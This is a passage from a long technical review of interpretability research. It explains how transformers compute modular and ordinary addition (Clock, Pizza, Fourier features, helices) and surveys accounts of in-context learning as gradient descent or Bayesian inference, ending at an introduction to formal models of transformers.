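The last step needs only matrix multiplication, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the network can store as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo P. The network needs no separate step to reduce the sum modulo P, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

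Take modulus 5 and k = 1, so that the numbers are 72° apart, and add 3 and 4.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The cosine of the sum is (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the sine is (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which represents 2. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network answers 2, which is 7 modulo 5.

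With modulus 113, neighbouring points on the circle are only about 3° apart and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a single frequency leaves almost no margin between right and wrong answers. The network of Nanda and colleagues adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each frequency arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order, so different wrong answers score close to the right one. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35.

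### Evidence from weights and ablations

The researchers found the algorithm with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embedding matrix, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas for the cosine and sine of w(a + b) explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along the ten matching directions.

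Ablations confirmed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest is mostly noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines gave a lower loss than the network itself.

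The multiplication in step 2 is less well explained. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency account for more than 85% of the variance in activity, and replacing the neurons with these formulas raised the loss by only 3%. This shows what the neurons compute, but not how the weights and the ReLU together perform the multiplication.

### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is called grokking.

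Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how far it had developed before the jump in accuracy. They kept only the five key frequencies in the logits and measured the loss, then removed only those frequencies and measured it again. The circuit grew gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only after weight decay then removed what the network had memorised. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks didn't grok. Barez and colleagues describe a later account in which a memorising and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. That account correctly predicted new variants of grokking.

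In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) recovered similar rotations without assuming them. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53 and searched automatically for a small subspace that is both necessary and sufficient for the task. When the networks grokked, adding one became a rotation within this subspace. The networks learned different frequencies, and with continued weight decay they accumulated more, up to nearly all 26 possible frequencies. The small number of frequencies in the original result may therefore depend on when training stops.

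Schiffman also looked for shared subspaces in six language models, but the tasks were subject–verb agreement and indirect object identification. The study doesn't link modular addition to arithmetic in language models.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other small networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm above the Clock and compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention learned the Clock. The other had constant attention, which always gives every position the same weight, and it learned an algorithm they called the Pizza.

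The Pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the modulus 5 example, 3 and 4 sit at 216° and 288°, and their midpoint is at 252°, at a distance of 0.81 from the centre. Two other pairs also sum to 2. The midpoint of 0 and 2 is at 72°, at a distance of 0.31, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 72°, at a distance of 1. All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the nearest line, and the regions around the lines look like pizza slices.

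For this, the network needs something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply the two inputs. The scores differ too:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and the algorithm can't determine which line it is on. The Pizza should therefore do worse on some differences between a and b, unlike the Clock. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by restricting each network to one circle at a time. For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%, because each circle does worse on different values of a − b.

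Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two algorithms as they varied attention strength and network width. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used no circles. So a circular embedding doesn't show which algorithm a network uses, even in a one-layer model.

How different the Clock and the Pizza are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. In a network that adds modulo 59, a wave of frequency 15 repeats about every four numbers, so it narrows the answer down to numbers roughly four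 apart. Waves of other frequencies narrow it down further. This describes what the two algorithms have in common, but predicting the effect of changing one weight still requires knowing which of them the network uses.

### How ordinary addition differs

Unlike modular addition, ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. Modulo 113, 60 + 55 is 2, but a language model has to answer 115, so it must get the size of the sum right as well as its position in a cycle. Ordinary addition also has no specified modulus. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Convergent Evolution* that sums up to 999 are the same modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111.

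Longer numbers do involve modular addition, because of how models split text into tokens. Llama 3 has one token for each number from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into groups of digits. Each group in the answer is then

(group from a + group from b + carry) modulo 1,000.

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters only on addition. Models trained on numbers of up to nine digits developed periodic patterns in their embeddings, and a linear classifier could read off a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. Models trained on sums that fit in one token developed patterns that varied from run to run, and the classifier did no better than chance. When the researchers switched to base 15, the classifier could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. Learning to add therefore doesn't necessarily produce periodic representations like those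 in the toy model. In these experiments, they appeared when the task contained modular sums.

### Fourier features in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They expressed the logits for all possible answers as a sum of waves. Slow waves favoured every number close to the right answer, while fast waves, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favoured every number with the same remainder as the right answer when divided by the period. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves together peak at 108.

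To test whether the model uses these waves, the researchers filtered them out of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The table shows the accuracy that remained. The MLP layers mainly supply the rough size of the answer and the attention layers mainly supply its exact remainder, though the last column shows that each can partly compensate for the other. The errors fit this account. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

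The model seems to get this method from pre-training. The same architecture trained from scratch on addition reached only 94.4% accuracy and showed no fast waves. Trained from scratch, GPT-2 small reached 54%, but it reached 100% when the researchers gave it the pre-trained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed.

Most of this evidence comes from a fine-tuned model, which might not add as an ordinary language model does. Zhou and colleagues also found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted without fine-tuning. They couldn't look inside GPT-4, but all its errors were multiples of 10, as one would expect if it got the remainder right and the size wrong. This is weak evidence, since any method that handles the last digit separately could produce the same errors.

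Two years later, the same four researchers and a colleague showed that these waves can appear even when a linear classifier can't read remainders from a model's embeddings. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including older word embeddings that don't come from language models. The peaks appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people use round numbers so often. An LSTM, an older type of network, had larger peaks than a transformer trained on the same text, but the classifier could read remainders only from the transformer's embeddings. The researchers also proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read a remainder.

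Fu and colleagues cite both Nanda and colleagues and the 2024 study as examples of work that inferred modular structure from such peaks. The criticism applies to the plots of spectra in those papers, but much less to the ablations, which show that removing the waves changes the answers.

### The helix and the missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made the most direct claim that the toy algorithm carries over. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without fine-tuning. They described each number a by

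a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

which gives nine values. The waves run in circles and the plain a moves along a line, so the shape is a generalised helix, like a spiral staircase. The straight part gives the model a sense of size, which the toy network neither has nor needs.

The researchers tested the helix by patching. They ran a model on a sum with a different first number, replaced its internal representation of that number with the helix fitted to the correct number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with equally many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. The helix did less well on integer division and on multiplying by 1.5, where a standard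 linear method with the same number of components worked better.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then runs a form of the Clock:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. The MLP layers 14–18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
3. The MLP layers 19–27 convert this helix into the logits for the answer.

There is good evidence for the first and third steps. About 20 of the model's 448 attention heads account for most of the effect of attention, and most of these fit one of the two expected roles. In the later layers, a helix for a + b can replace much of the residual stream at the last token. The researchers also fitted waves to the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with these waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the accuracy it had with the real inputs.

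The mechanism of the second step would identify the algorithm, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't know it. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities but couldn't isolate them. A Clock, a Pizza or a table of remainders could each produce a helix for a + b from helices for a and b. The experiments therefore support a periodic representation of the inputs and the answer much better than they support the Clock. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

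### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models and concluded that they have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on the four basic operations. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP layers (1.5% of each layer) were enough for the model to answer correctly. The researchers sorted these neurons by which prompts activate them and matched 91% to a simple rule. One neuron, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of those numbers. Others respond when one of the operands is even or falls within a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the logit of the right answer, and the sum of these contributions determines the output.

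In one test, the researchers ablated all the neurons assigned to a rule. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other prompts. In another test, they used the rules to select the neurons that should matter for a particular prompt. Ablating these did far more damage than ablating the same number of neurons from other rules. These results show that the rules predict which neurons matter. However, the researchers chose the categories by eye and acknowledge that this imposes human ideas on the model.

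The heuristics in Pythia-6.9B developed gradually over training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. Fu and colleagues also saw readable remainders emerge smoothly during ordinary language training. Both results differ from the sudden jump in the toy network.

The two accounts disagree less than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever the sum is even follows a heuristic, but its activation is also a wave with period 2. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 provides the same kind of information as a slow wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features exist but call them only part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts mainly disagree about whether the pieces form a system that works for all numbers, as in the toy model, or an accumulated collection that works for most.

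In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a simplified copy built from learned features. They found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. The second path uses features that act like entries in a lookup table. For example, one feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. This is addition modulo 10 without any visible rotation. The split between size and remainder matches what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. But a method that breaks activity into separate features could also make a rotation look like a table, so the result doesn't rule out trigonometry.

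Most of these studies use numbers that fit into one token, so the model never has to write down a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines sums of several longer numbers. At each position in the answer, the model's representations cluster by the digit it is about to write, and within each cluster they separate by the carry from the right. *Close enough?* (2026) describes related work on ten-digit sums, in which errors tend to be off by one because noise pushes the internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. The toy network has no counterpart to this. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that pre-trained models rely on heuristics because their training data never forced them to learn a systematic carry, so a model trained differently might not rely on them.

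### Months, weekdays and base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary addition, and then converting 14 into February. It does the same with weekdays and hours. This method differs from the toy algorithm, which one would expect language models to use here if anywhere, since the question is addition modulo 12 and the models represent the months in a circle.

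The evidence comes from patching between tasks. The researchers first searched, separately for each task, for a small subspace of the residual stream that holds the answer. They then copied the contents of these subspaces from one kind of prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum made it write 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Even when the model got a month question wrong, as with "twenty months after October", this patch revealed the correct sum (30 in this case) 63% of the time, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

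The addition takes place largely in the MLP of layer 18 and depends on 28 of its neurons (0.2%). Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and none has a period of 7, 12 or 24. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo the group's period.

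Feucht and colleagues' study of Llama-3.1-8B is the best evidence so far that more than the toy network's representation of numbers carries over to full models. Llama computes a sum on several circles at once and combines the results, much as the toy network does. But the circles' periods come from the decimal system rather than the task, and the model uses them to compute an ordinary sum. Even on a modular task, it adds first and then reduces the sum by the modulus, and the study didn't trace how it does this second step. The periodic representation and the principle of combining several periods have therefore transferred, but the complete algorithm has not. This evidence comes from only one model.

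Two of the 28 neurons have period 2. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, the other only when both are even. Nikankin and colleagues would count each as a heuristic, but together they form one part of the periodic system. Removing just these two shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

Feucht and colleagues also found a possible source for the multiplication that earlier studies couldn't isolate. Each neuron in Llama's gated MLP layers multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, one value depends mainly on the first number, a, and the other mainly on the second, b, in about 17 of the 28 neurons. These neurons therefore multiply a function of a by a function of b, as the Clock requires. But on plain sums, both values depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, and the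 researchers don't reduce what these neurons do to the trigonometric identities.

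## In-context learning as gradient descent

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the transformer's attention layers do this by running gradient descent on a small model that exists only in its activations.

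The idea combines three claims:

- A transformer can implement gradient descent.
- A transformer trained on regression (predicting numbers from examples) does so.
- A language model trained on ordinary text does so.

One suitable set of weights is enough to prove that a transformer can implement gradient descent in context. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds such weights, and the answer may differ between regression and text.

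### One gradient step as an attention layer

Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, followed by a new input x_query whose answer the model has to predict. A linear model predicts w · x, and one can fit it by minimising

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

If w starts at 0, the step gives w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, so the prediction for the new input is

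(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query).

An attention head computes something very similar. Linear attention, a simplified version, skips the softmax and weights each value by the dot product of its key and the query. If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the answers yᵢ, and the output matrix multiplies by η/N, the head's output is exactly the prediction above.

For example, take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and η = 0.4.

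| Example | Key × query | Times value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 × 4 = 24 |

The sum is 30, and multiplying it by η/N = 0.2 gives 6. The attention layer gets this result without explicitly computing the weight w. Gradient descent first computes w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, then uses it to get the same prediction, 2 × 3 = 6.

The rule y = 2x also gives 6, but one step finds it only because this learning rate is ideal for these inputs. With η = 0.2, the first step gives 3. More layers can then take more steps if each layer also subtracts what the model already predicts from every answer. After the first step, the examples become (1, 1) and (2, 2), and a second layer adds 1.5 to the prediction. The successive predictions are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6.

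The exact solution here is w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ² = 10/5, which requires division. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that attention naturally computes the products of inputs that gradient descent needs, and that gradient descent in effect performs the division through repeated multiplication and addition.

The construction proves the first claim, but for an idealised transformer:

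- Its attention has no softmax.
- Each token contains both an input and its answer, whereas in text these are separate tokens.
- It trains only on regression tasks, always in the format in which the researchers test it.

The basic toy also has no MLP layers or LayerNorm.

### What regression-trained toys learn

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on an endless supply of new regression tasks. Each task had a random linear rule and ten noiseless examples with ten-dimensional inputs. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, using the learning rate that worked best on average over 10,000 tasks.

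The trained layer and the constructed layer had the same loss and made almost identical predictions. Similar predictions can come from different algorithms, so the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for one arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrices closely matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well.

The layer also failed where gradient descent fails. The researchers had tuned both for inputs between −1 and 1, and a learning rate that suits this range is too high for larger inputs. On larger inputs, the error of both grew in the same way. The researchers also applied the layer 50 times in a row, although it had been trained to be applied only once. With the same damping on each update, the layer's loss fell just as the loss of repeated gradient descent did. Together with the match in weights, these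 results are very good evidence for the second claim in the smallest toy model.

Theory also gives a reason to expect this result. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, one gradient step is the best that a single layer of linear attention can do. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) finds a more general optimum, in which the layer takes larger steps in some directions than in others. So training finds gradient descent partly because such a simple layer can't do better, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the result to larger models.

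### Adding back the missing parts

**Depth.** Transformers with several layers of linear attention generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step:

x ← x − γXXᵀx,

where the columns of X are the example inputs. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, a learning rate low enough for the steep directions is very slow in the flat ones. GD++ shrinks the inputs most where they vary most, which evens this out. For a model that applied one layer twice, a learning rate and a single γ were enough for an almost perfect match. A model with five different layers needed a separate learning rate and γ for each. The simple rescaling was then no longer enough to average its weights with the constructed ones without raising the loss, and the match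 got worse far from the training range. The evidence for deeper models is therefore mostly about behaviour, and every extra fitted number makes a match easier to get.

A single softmax head could not match gradient descent. For small z, the exponential eᶻ is roughly 1 + z, so each example gets a weight proportional to 1 + z instead of z, and the 1 adds an unwanted average of all the answers. A second head can subtract this average, because (1 + z₁) − (1 + z₂) = z₁ − z₂. Trained layers with two heads did this. The unwanted entries in the heads' matrices had opposite signs and nearly cancelled. The loss came much closer to that of gradient descent but didn't quite reach it.

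Adding LayerNorm to linear attention made the models worse at the task and less similar to gradient descent. The researchers suggest that LayerNorm discards information about the inputs and answers. However, these models did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training.

**MLP layers.** An MLP layer before the attention layer lets the model learn curves. The MLP turns each input x into features m(x), and the attention layer takes a gradient step on a linear model of those features, with m(xᵢ) · m(x_query) in place of xᵢ · x_query. The researchers tested this on sine waves with random heights and phases, each given by ten points. The trained model's initial guesses and final predictions resembled those of a control in which they trained the MLP but fixed the attention weights to those of the construction.

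When inputs and answers were separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer began to respond strongly to the neighbouring token. This suggests that the first layer copies each answer to its input's position and the second takes the gradient step. The first layer learned to do this only with softmax. It resembles the previous-token head in an induction circuit, except that each input token attends to the answer after it. Heads in a language model can't attend to later tokens, so they would have to copy the input to the answer's position instead.

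This restriction, known as the causal mask, also changes the algorithm. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, the same construction then performs online gradient descent, which processes the examples in sequence. Its step size never shrinks, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution.

von Oswald and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can explain in-context learning in standard transformers with softmax and LayerNorm. That goes further than their results, because they tested these two parts separately, in models with one or two layers, and both made the match worse. Elsewhere in the same paper they are more careful, and expect their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

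### The argument for language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that language models do the same with ordinary text. They started from a linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training example adds its error signal eᵢ times its input xᵢ to the weights, so for a new input x the layer computes

(W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ)x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ · x).

The last sum is linear attention with keys xᵢ and values eᵢ. Dai and colleagues then use the equation in reverse, starting from a language model's attention. If they drop the softmax, the examples in the prompt contribute a sum of the same form, which one can call a weight update.

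This step is much weaker than the regression result. Any linear attention has this form, whatever its values contain. In the toy regression model, the values are the known answers, so we know exactly which error the update reduces, but the derivation for language models doesn't identify such an error.

The argument therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model's key and value matrices on the same examples, in the same order, for one pass. On average, the prompted model also got right more than 85% of the test cases that fine-tuning corrected. However, the smaller model with examples in its prompt got 75.5% of all test cases right, averaged over the six tasks, so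 a large overlap is unsurprising. The two methods also changed the attention layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about 0 for random changes.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the smaller model and added an untrained model with random weights as a control. The untrained model can't learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. Without the original study's normalisation of the outputs, the average similarity over five tasks was about 0.09 for both models. The normalisation was a problem because it can give two large, unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. On a separate measure, which compared changes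 in attention weights, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on three of the five tasks.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, a layer's output can depend only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on later layers, because the error passes backwards through them. They designed a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only the information available at that layer. It raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They say a looser correspondence remains possible.

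### Comparing prompts with actual gradient descent

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that earlier work is weak evidence about models trained on text, because it showed only what transformers can do, or what they do after special training.

Some of their objections concern the weights. The construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA-7B's matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weak, because the same computation in rotated coordinates would use matrices with few zeros. A stronger objection is that the output matrix contains η/N, so the weights depend on the number of examples, while a language model has to handle prompts of any length.

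Shen and colleagues also compared how much the order of the examples affects in-context learning and gradient descent. Order affects a language model's predictions when the examples are in its prompt, but it makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages the error over all examples, so the two can't match exactly. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam do depend on order when they process examples in sequence, so the researchers tested both. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders. Its predictions varied significantly more when the examples were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them with either method.

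For their main comparison, Shen and colleagues used four language tasks with one to eight examples, and fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. They then compared the ten most probable tokens from the prompted and fine-tuned models. These agreed less than the results of two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On news classification, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512, and in most settings prompting did better with the same few examples. They suggest that a prompted model may recognise a task it already knows instead of learning it from scratch. This would fit the evidence that function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, matter most for few-shot learning in larger models.

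These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model itself, but weaker evidence against the kind of gradient descent in the regression toy, which updates a small internal model. Shen and colleagues looked for such a model in only two likely places and acknowledge that they couldn't search all the others. They also accept that a claim about every task may be too strong and that a narrower one could still hold.

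Numerical regression would be a fairer test, since that is the task the toy model performs. Such a test is possible because pretrained language models are good at regression from examples in a prompt, as *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports. The paper also says that the extent to which these models use gradient descent is still debated.

### Exact equivalences

One reply to these criticisms is a theorem that needs no linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output at the query without the examples, and a′ the output with them. Then the change

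ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

has exactly the same effect as the examples, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. One can add the examples one at a time and write the resulting series of changes as gradient descent.

The theorem holds for any prompt, for untrained networks and for recurrent networks, so it can't show that a model has learned a learning algorithm. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that one can write any series of additive changes as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. They also stress that the model never computes ΔW. ΔW also depends on the query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries.

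The experiments are more informative than the theorem. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual fine-tuning and reduced the error in a similar way. This supports the second claim for a transformer with softmax attention, but the experiments included no such comparison on a language model.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes a similar correspondence for prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. It relates attention to policy gradient methods, which make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

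### Bayesian accounts

A rival account describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model starts with a prior probability for each task, updates these probabilities using the examples, and averages its predictions over the tasks that remain plausible.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea on small transformers trained on a fixed number of tasks. It compared them with two ideal predictors: a memorising predictor, which considers only the tasks seen in training, and a generalising predictor, which considers every task the same source could have produced. In linear regression, the generalising predictor amounts to ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero to allow for noise.

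These predictors can give different results from each other and from a gradient step. Suppose the examples are again (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and the answers contain noise with variance 1.

| Method | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One gradient step, η = 0.4 | 6 |
| Ridge regression, if slopes vary around 0 with variance 1 | 5 |
| Memorising, if training contained only the slopes 1 and 2.5 | 6.9 |

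In the last row, the examples fit a slope of 2.5 much better than a slope of 1, so the predictor puts 87% of its weight on 2.5.

As the number of training tasks increased, the transformers shifted from memorising to generalising. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised first and memorised later in training. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted this with a formula that weighs how well each strategy fits the data against how complex it is. With three fitted parameters, it predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used for fitting. The plain gradient-descent account has no counterpart to the memorising phase, because a fixed starting point and learning rate can't store a list of separate tasks.

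However, the formula uses only the models' outputs, so it describes what they compute but not how, and gradient descent might still be the method. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, ridge regression gives the Bayesian average when the noise and the prior expectations are Gaussian, and gradient descent can approximate it step by step. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar hypothesis, that larger transformers come closer to Bayesian inference because they can take more gradient steps. This would also fit experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, summarised by Shen and colleagues, in which small transformers behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like exact least squares.

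The Bayesian account also has gaps when applied to language models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies it to large models by treating a prompt as evidence about hidden concepts. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the mathematical results rest on specific assumptions and don't prove that models treat arbitrary natural-language prompts this way. An ideal Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as independent would also give the same answer in any order, so the order effects in LLaMA-7B count against exact Bayesian inference of this kind as well as against ordinary gradient descent.

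## Formal models of transformers and the parts they omit

The gradient-descent construction shows that a transformer can do one task. Some theorists study what transformers can do in general. They replace the transformer with an abstract machine simple enough for proofs, then derive which tasks the machine can solve for inputs of any length. They predict that those tasks are easy for transformers and all others are hard. The machine is a mathematical toy model and, like other toy models, omits parts of the transformer.

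Different formal models of transformers make conflicting predictions. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) applied seven theories to the same tasks and compared their predictions with what trained models could do.

### Three abstract machines

Some theories assume **hard attention**, in which each head puts all its attention on exactly one position instead of spreading it over many, as an ordinary softmax head does. A hard-attention head can check whether a string of bits contains only 1s by looking for a 0, but it can't tally the 0s and 1s because it retrieves only one position. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves what such transformers can do if each position sees only earlier ones and has no position embedding. They can check the order in which symbols occur,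 but they can't count in cycles, which is necessary to tell odd from even.

**C-RASP**, a small programming language from *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), makes the opposite simplification. Its attention is soft but uniform, so a head can only average over all the positions so far. Information moves between positions only through counts of the form

C(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i where B(j) is true,

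where B is some yes-or-no property. After the bits 1 0 1 1 0, a program can count three 1s and two 0s and compare the two numbers. Every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a softmax transformer, so writing a program for a task proves that some transformer can do it.

**BAPO** (bounded attention prefix oracle), from *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025), limits communication between two parts of an input, which is split at an arbitrary point. The machine must find the answer from the second part, a few-bit summary of the first part, and a few individual tokens it picks from the first part. A task is easy if the number of bits and tokens doesn't have to grow with the input's length. Parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd, is easy because one bit can record whether the first part had an odd number of 1s. Majority, which asks whether at least half the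 bits are 1, is hard because the summary has to contain a count, and larger counts take more bits.

The other four theories are

- AC⁰, which also assumes hard attention but lets positions look both ways, and compares transformers to circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates,
- TC⁰, which allows soft attention and adds gates that check whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold,
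- MPC (massively parallel computation), which treats positions as computers that exchange messages in rounds, and
- Sensitivity, which concerns what transformers can learn, not what they can compute.

Altabaa and colleagues call the theory based on Yang and colleagues' result "Star-free", after the class of languages in its title.

### The test

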